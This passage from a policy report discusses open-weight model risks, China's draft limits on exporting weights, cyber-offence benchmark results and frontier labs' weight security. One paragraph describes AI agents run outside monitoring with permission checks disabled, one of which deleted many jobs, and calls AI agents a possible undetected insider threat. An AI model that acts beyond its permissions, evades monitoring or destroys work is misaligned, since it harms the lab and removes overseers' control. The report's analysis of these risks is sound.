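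A developer can report much more than Z.ai did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates a new model, Beam, "Limited" on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. Outside evaluations supported some of these conclusions. The developer ran each automated biology test three times and compared Beam with 12 open models. Three open models, two of them Chinese, graded the answers on some of the tests.

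Eight of those 12 open models come from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. American companies still publish weights, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is on the list. But in August, the strongest American open models ranked behind Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which tied for first among open models on a widely used index of general ability. American open releases currently pose less danger partly because American companies don't publish the weights of their best models.

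### How far behind the open models are

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model starts from a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage it completes, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

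The institutes also had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, so a real company would usually be harder to break into.

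The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards off, so the gap between 32.2% and 76.2% measures ability, not the help that an ordinary criminal could get. A criminal who signs up for an American model faces those safeguards, but could download Kimi K3 and use the full ability behind its 32.2% score.

According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The two governments' institutes had also measured GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, which suggests that Z.ai's scores are reasonably comparable with theirs. If so, the best score for an open model rose by 22 points in about a month. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 found slightly more known vulnerabilities than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but was worse than both at exploiting them.

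Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April. A model with broadly similar skills was free to download less than five months later.

That is consistent with AISI's estimate of the lag. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks, and found that they performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI didn't try hard to elicit the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. Its figures cover only cyber ability, so they don't show how far open models trail in biology.

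Distillation may partly explain how Chinese models are catching up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They did not prove it, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. If they are right, American research is helping to produce Chinese open models that Americans can't control.

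### China's draft limits on exporting weights

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft adds 14 technologies to the banned category and 26 to the restricted one. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI.

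| What leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers from a model, through a website, an app or a developer's interface | No control |
| Weights of a model trained on China's "core data" | Ban |
| Weights of a model trained on "important data" | Licence, whatever the model's size |
| Weights of a model that passes 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters or a ranking test | Licence |
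| Open release of technology that needs a licence | Simplified procedure |
| Technology already public through open releases or papers | No control |

*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, for the rules on data. Those rules protect Chinese secrets, but the rest of the draft comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also wants to prevent misuse, including misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

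Leaving online services alone makes sense for safety as well as commercial reasons, because DeepSeek can still block a foreign customer who asks its chatbot for help with an attack.

The three thresholds would treat recent models differently. Forkast (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, so a new model of that size would need a licence. GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, although it is much better at writing exploits. By the usual rule of thumb, it would pass the compute threshold only if Z.ai had trained it on at least

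10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 52 trillion tokens.

That is well above the 15 to 36 trillion training tokens usual for large models in 2024 and 2025. The figure is higher still if GLM-5.3, like Mistral Large 3, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Later rounds of training would add some compute. The ranking test is therefore the most likely of the three to cover a small but very capable model like GLM-5.3. It would work for catastrophic risk only if the ranking reflected dangerous abilities, since a model can be excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else.

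The bigger weakness is the treatment of open releases. The commerce ministry promises simplified licensing for them, and Yuyuan Tantian describes it as automatic, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In trade law, officials normally grant an automatic licence to anyone who files the right papers, mainly to track trade. If the ministries intend that kind of licence, a company might face more scrutiny for sending weights privately to one foreign customer than for publishing them worldwide.

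One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on October 16, and requires exporters to register certain transfers of technology abroad while the ministries finish the rules. Yuyuan Tantian said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. Six days would be very little time to test seriously for dangerous capabilities, although officials may already have been familiar with the companies' models.

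Public comments closed on November 15. As of early December, no final version of the list appears to be public, so the licensing thresholds are still only proposed and registration is the only part in force. Still, the draft goes further than Framework 3.0, which is voluntary. If the ministries adopted it with a substantive review of open releases, it could become China's first binding check on dangerous abilities in frontier models.

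Some Chinese scholars want such a review. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing, of Nankai University, for three levels of control: a simple filing for basic models, a security assessment for frontier models, and little or no open release for the most sensitive ones. Huang Li would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find software vulnerabilities, and the vulnerability criterion would almost certainly rule out GLM-5.3.

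Beijing can stop open releases whenever it likes, so it has chosen to tolerate them so far. Webster (2026) suggests in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials don't yet see an unacceptable threat to China. They may also expect American laboratories to run into any new danger first, which would give China a few months to react. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might change their minds. This account of Chinese thinking is plausible, but waiting for a warning is risky if the first one comes from a model that is already public.

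### American law on open release

No US law requires a developer such as Nvidia or Meta to get permission before publishing a model's weights, even if the model is as capable as Fable 5. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, but Cheung and Wang note that it did not restrict published weights. The state frontier laws do not forbid publication either.

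The Commerce Department might try to stop such a release with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but the letter would have to arrive before the developer uploaded the weights. The emergency powers proposed in the FRONTIER Act would have the same limit.

According to Cheung and Wang, some people in Washington were by July discussing a ban on open models from particular countries, or labels showing a model's origin. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open models. A ban on Chinese models might keep American companies from depending on them, and the government could press Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many of them, to take them down. But a hacker in another country could still use a copy from elsewhere.

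Neither government requires a model to pass a misuse test before its developer publishes the weights. China has gone slightly further on paper, with a registration duty in force and a draft that could support a real review. American companies are safer in practice because the leading ones choose to keep their best models closed, but they are as free to change that choice as Chinese companies are.

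### The benefits, and the attacks

Open-weight models have several advantages. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. A company that builds on one doesn't have to fear that the developer will withdraw it, a worry that grew after foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to weights.

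Open-weight models can help defenders too. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach by OpenAI's agents after a commercial frontier model refused to help. Axios cites Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs.

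Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. For now, Papadatos has the stronger argument. Open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, which gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools, but this is little help to a hospital that needs a year to replace its old software.

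Open models also help defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can repair a flaw as soon as a model finds it. If an open model helped someone make a new pathogen, other people couldn't protect themselves by downloading the same model, and a vaccine would take months at best.

A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run such large models at a scale that would threaten China. Webster agrees that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware. But an attacker doesn't need the capacity to serve many users. AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed Claude models in its comparison. Those estimates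 use the developers' advertised prices. Running a private copy might cost more, but a criminal gang could afford even ten times as much.

The security company Dream reported in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The case is worrying but not conclusive about open weights, because an open-source agent can send requests to a closed model. Misuse of open models is also hard to count. When a criminal uses Claude or ChatGPT, the company may notice, close the account and publish a report. Z.ai would not see the same attack if the criminal ran GLM-5.3 on a rented server, so the public record probably understates how much attackers use open models.

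### Do chip shortages make companies publish?

If export controls push Chinese companies towards open release, keeping chips among allies helps cause one of the dangers it is meant to prevent. The controls could plausibly have this effect because a developer that keeps its model closed needs chips to serve customers as well as to train the next model. A developer short of chips can instead publish the weights, let other people run the model on their own machines, and still gain users and a reputation. Moonshot and Alibaba have also sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that host their models.

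Chinese developers are short of chips. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power. By Liang's account, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Publishing weights helps Chinese chipmakers, which can tune their products to run the most popular models.

The pattern among Chinese companies partly fits this explanation. ByteDance, which has a huge business, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, a large cloud provider, sold the best versions of some Qwen models only through its own service, but later went back to publishing the weights of its top model, Qwen 3.8 Max. Smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot published the weights of their best models. But large companies also have existing customers to sell to, and small ones need publicity, so the same pattern could appear without a compute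 shortage.

The timing suggests that the chip shortage was not the main reason Z.ai began releasing open weights. The company kept its flagship model closed in 2024, when American chip controls had been in place for more than a year. Li Zixuan, who directs its product strategy, says Z.ai changed course after seeing the fame that DeepSeek won with its open R1 model in January 2025. He adds that American customers would not trust a service run by a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to offer the weights to enter that market. More chips would not have changed those customers' distrust.

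Marketing also seems to have mattered. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers on June 13, the day after Fable 5 went offline. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) thinks Z.ai was taking advantage of anger at Anthropic, and that Chinese laboratories have taken every chance for easy publicity. Developers with plenty of chips publish weights too. Nvidia, which makes the chips, does so, and Meta published its Llama models for years while owning one of the world's largest stocks of them. Mistral also publishes weights in France, which the export controls don't restrict.

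The compute shortage is therefore probably a contributing cause, but it would be wrong to blame export controls for most Chinese open releases. The chance of a dangerous open release is the chance that a Chinese developer reaches a dangerous level of capability, multiplied by the chance that it then publishes the weights. The more that denying compute slows Chinese developers, the more the shortage would have to encourage open releases for the policy to backfire.

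Suppose, again with invented figures, that without denial these chances are 0.4 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.24. If denial cuts the first chance to 0.2, it reduces dangerous releases even if every such developer publishes, because the product cannot exceed 0.2. But if denial cuts the first chance only to 0.35, a fairly small rise in the chance of publishing, from 0.6 to about 0.69 (0.24 ÷ 0.35), would cancel the benefit, and any larger rise would increase dangerous releases.

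Liang's remark that China is two years behind in compute supports the first case. AISI found that open models trail by only 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, which supports the second case and is more relevant to an attacker.

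## How well laboratories protect their model weights

Chinese open models trail the best closed American ones by several months, and a thief who copied an American laboratory's weights could close that gap immediately. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but running it takes far fewer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a file of about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An excluded state with that file would have the capability that export controls deny it, without needing the chips to train the model. It would also avoid many of the safeguards. For example, the classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable 5 are separate programs that a thief could leave behind.

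Theft could undo the benefit of denial in the earlier illustrative calculation, where moving capability to safer allies cut expected failures from 0.17 to 0.13. If stolen weights restore the excluded bloc's original 0.4 chance of dangerous capability, the total becomes 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. That is worse than the 0.17 expected without denial, because the allies have gained capability while the excluded bloc has lost none. The benefit disappears once theft restores two thirds of the capability that denial took away. This comparison somewhat understates the case for denial, since spies could steal weights under either policy, but they have more reason to do so when their own country can't train a comparable model.

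### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at RAND. Each level on the scale describes the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. The researchers examined 38 routes to a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

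| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state hacking agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The same agencies, in most of their top-priority operations |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most here because protection against the leading states begins at level 4. Limiting how fast data can leave the building helps by giving staff time to notice a theft. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. Anthropic has such a limit, but *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, notes that Anthropic enforces it through the network, whereas level 4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

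Level 5 would change how a laboratory works. The design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* uses one-way data links and would require operators to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. Those limits might suit a data centre that only runs finished models, but researchers who change their code every day would find it very hard to work under them.

### What developers say about themselves

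Anthropic has published the most about its security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, lists ten controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to weights. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten. Its protections cover attacks by criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not by sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer protects against those attackers.

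The newest outside judgement appeared in the Financial Times on December 4, 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. The objection concerns whether Anthropic has reached level 3, but the company had already conceded in August that it might not be able to stop a capable state.

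| Developer | What it has said about its security | Public outside rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protects weights against most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers | Level 3 or just below |
| OpenAI | Requires extra security for models with "critical" capabilities, even before release | Level 3 or just below |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended level 2 in 2025 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that automate AI research | None known |
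| xAI | Said in 2025 that it could stop a motivated attacker without state backing | None known |
| Meta | Promised in 2025 to protect its riskiest models as far as feasible and "commercially practicable" | None known |
| Mistral | Has no public safety framework | None known |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Have no public safety framework | None known |

Google DeepMind's entry is a recommendation and does not show what level the company has reached. OpenAI's rule covers models that exist only inside the company, which is better than applying only at release, but attacksurfaceai finds details of the extra measures vague or missing. By July 2025, OpenAI had reportedly tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025).

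Outsiders know even less about the Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some useful mechanisms for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with a security team that shares responsibility for the safety of its Qwen models. Neither observation shows how hard it would be to steal either company's weights. No public evidence establishes whether Chinese security is better or worse than American security.

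Anthropic's openness also lets readers see where its standards have slipped. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

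Anthropic's planned security improvements may also come too late. Its October 2026 roadmap sets a target of July 1, 2027 for a broad hardening of its systems. In the same document, the company says it is plausible that its models could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, though it had given physical security less attention.

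Anthropic has a model that appears to be stronger than Mythos and does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a dangerous model from release does not protect it from theft, and the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this one has only the same level of protection as the company's other models.

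### Thefts, leaks and intrusions

American courts have convicted people and companies of stealing technology for use in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking files about Google's AI chips and data centres. The case shows that an insider could remove valuable secrets from a leading developer, but not that he could have removed a model. In 2018 a jury convicted the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel of stealing an American supplier's control software, which it then used in its own turbines.

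Model weights have leaked through people who had permission to hold them. Meta shared its first Llama model with selected researchers in 2023, and within about a week copies were circulating online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked an older Mistral model. These leaks are a reason to worry about every partner and data centre that receives a copy of a model's weights, including the new sites in the Gulf.

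Intruders have also used restricted models without taking the weights. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling firms gained unauthorised access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks and, according to thezvi, could hold unrestricted conversations with it. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and ai.rud.is reports that they did not access any weights or customer data.

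An AI model used inside a laboratory could also be an insider threat. Anthropic disclosed that an employee had run AI agents on a cluster holding very sensitive resources, outside the company's monitoring and with permission checks turned off. Staff noticed only because one agent deleted a large number of other jobs, probably by mistake, so an agent that only copied something might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters.

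### Copying without stealing

Distillation gives a competitor some of a model's abilities without its weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it, and they call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

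Anthropic had earlier published its own count for three of the six. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* reports that MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share is less than 1% of the total, but it may still have been useful, because Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack if the copy clearly improves.

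When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company denied training the model on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying base model contained text written by other companies' AI, which could explain some resemblance between the models. The denial predates Anthropic's count and the agencies' advisory, and it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

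The accusers have commercial and political interests, and "core" is a strong word for distillation, whose contribution is hard to measure. A company that distils a model still needs its own chips and engineers, and gets an imperfect copy. But the agencies' account fits the short lag between closed American models and open Chinese ones. Even level 5 security would not prevent distillation, because a distiller uses the same service as a paying customer. As a defence, Anthropic now rewrites some of the text that Claude produces between steps of a task. In the company's tests, this clearly reduced what a copy learned about coding and cyberattacks, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass it.

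### What the law requires

No American or British law requires a frontier developer to reach a particular level on RAND's scale. California, New York and Illinois only require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" protection, and its Code of Practice requires signatories to plan for insiders and non-state attackers, but developers largely decide for themselves whether to prepare for attacks by a hostile state.

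Chinese law requires companies to grade their computer systems from one to five according to the damage a breach would do, register the more important ones with the police and, from level 3 upwards, submit them to regular outside assessment. These grades measure a system's importance, while RAND's levels measure the attacker it can withstand, so level 3 means different things on the two scales. The grades Chinese laboratories have given the machines that hold their weights are not public. The scheme could protect the weights better than anything in American law, or it could add paperwork without making them safer.

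Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Both proposals make sense, because a legal minimum would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones, and companies can't easily prepare for a foreign intelligence service whose methods only their own governments know.

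### Against a determined state

The leading allied laboratories are not secure enough to stop a state that makes stealing their weights a priority. The two developers that raters consider most careful both fall short of security level 4, and nobody has shown that Google or xAI does better. Chinese hackers have already breached Microsoft, the State Department and American telecoms companies, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an investigation that found neither the laboratories nor the data centres secure enough to stop state theft.

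No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, although China has had a motive for years. The distillation campaigns are also weak evidence against theft, because a company that already had Claude's weights would hardly need thousands of fake accounts to query it. But an intelligence service could keep stolen weights for its own hackers without telling any company, and a skilled thief might leave no trace.

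The same weakness is also more dangerous in an American laboratory than in a Chinese one if the thief is another state. Chinese spies who stole Anthropic's best model would gain a capability China lacks, while American spies who stole DeepSeek's would mostly gain a worse version of something the United States already has. Allied laboratories therefore need better security than Chinese ones just to keep the risk of spreading capability to another state the same. This doesn't apply to theft by criminals, who could do harm with a model from either country.

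If export controls widened the American lead from months to two years, a stolen model would be worth far more, and the incentive to steal one would grow. Anthropic also expects that incentive to grow as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

Stronger security would take time that developers are reluctant to lose. Rosen says they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, which could slow their work. A lead over China should give them that time, but the two developers with public ratings have not used it to reach level 4, probably because they are also racing each other.

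Laboratories also hold research know-how worth stealing, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale to cover it. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. A state short of chips would value it highly, since better methods produce the same capability from less compute. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A thief could steal such a discovery without copying files as large as a model's weights.

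### Weights that will be published anyway

Weight security matters much less for a model that its developer is about to publish. A thief who copied Kimi K3 on the day it went online would have had it 11 days before the public could download it. Weak security at Moonshot AI, its developer, could therefore add little to the danger created by publishing it.

Protecting weights for even a few days can matter if defenders use that time to look for flaws. If criminals had stolen GLM-5.3's weights when Z.ai first gave its security partners access, they could have started looking for the same flaws as early as the partners did.

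China's unreleased models need protection for the same reasons as American ones. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and any developer may be withholding a model it considers too dangerous to publish. Security will become more important if Beijing adopts its draft export rules and uses them to stop some open releases. A licence requirement might lead DeepSeek to withhold a dangerous model, but if its security were only at RAND's level 2, a well-organised criminal gang could still steal the weights.
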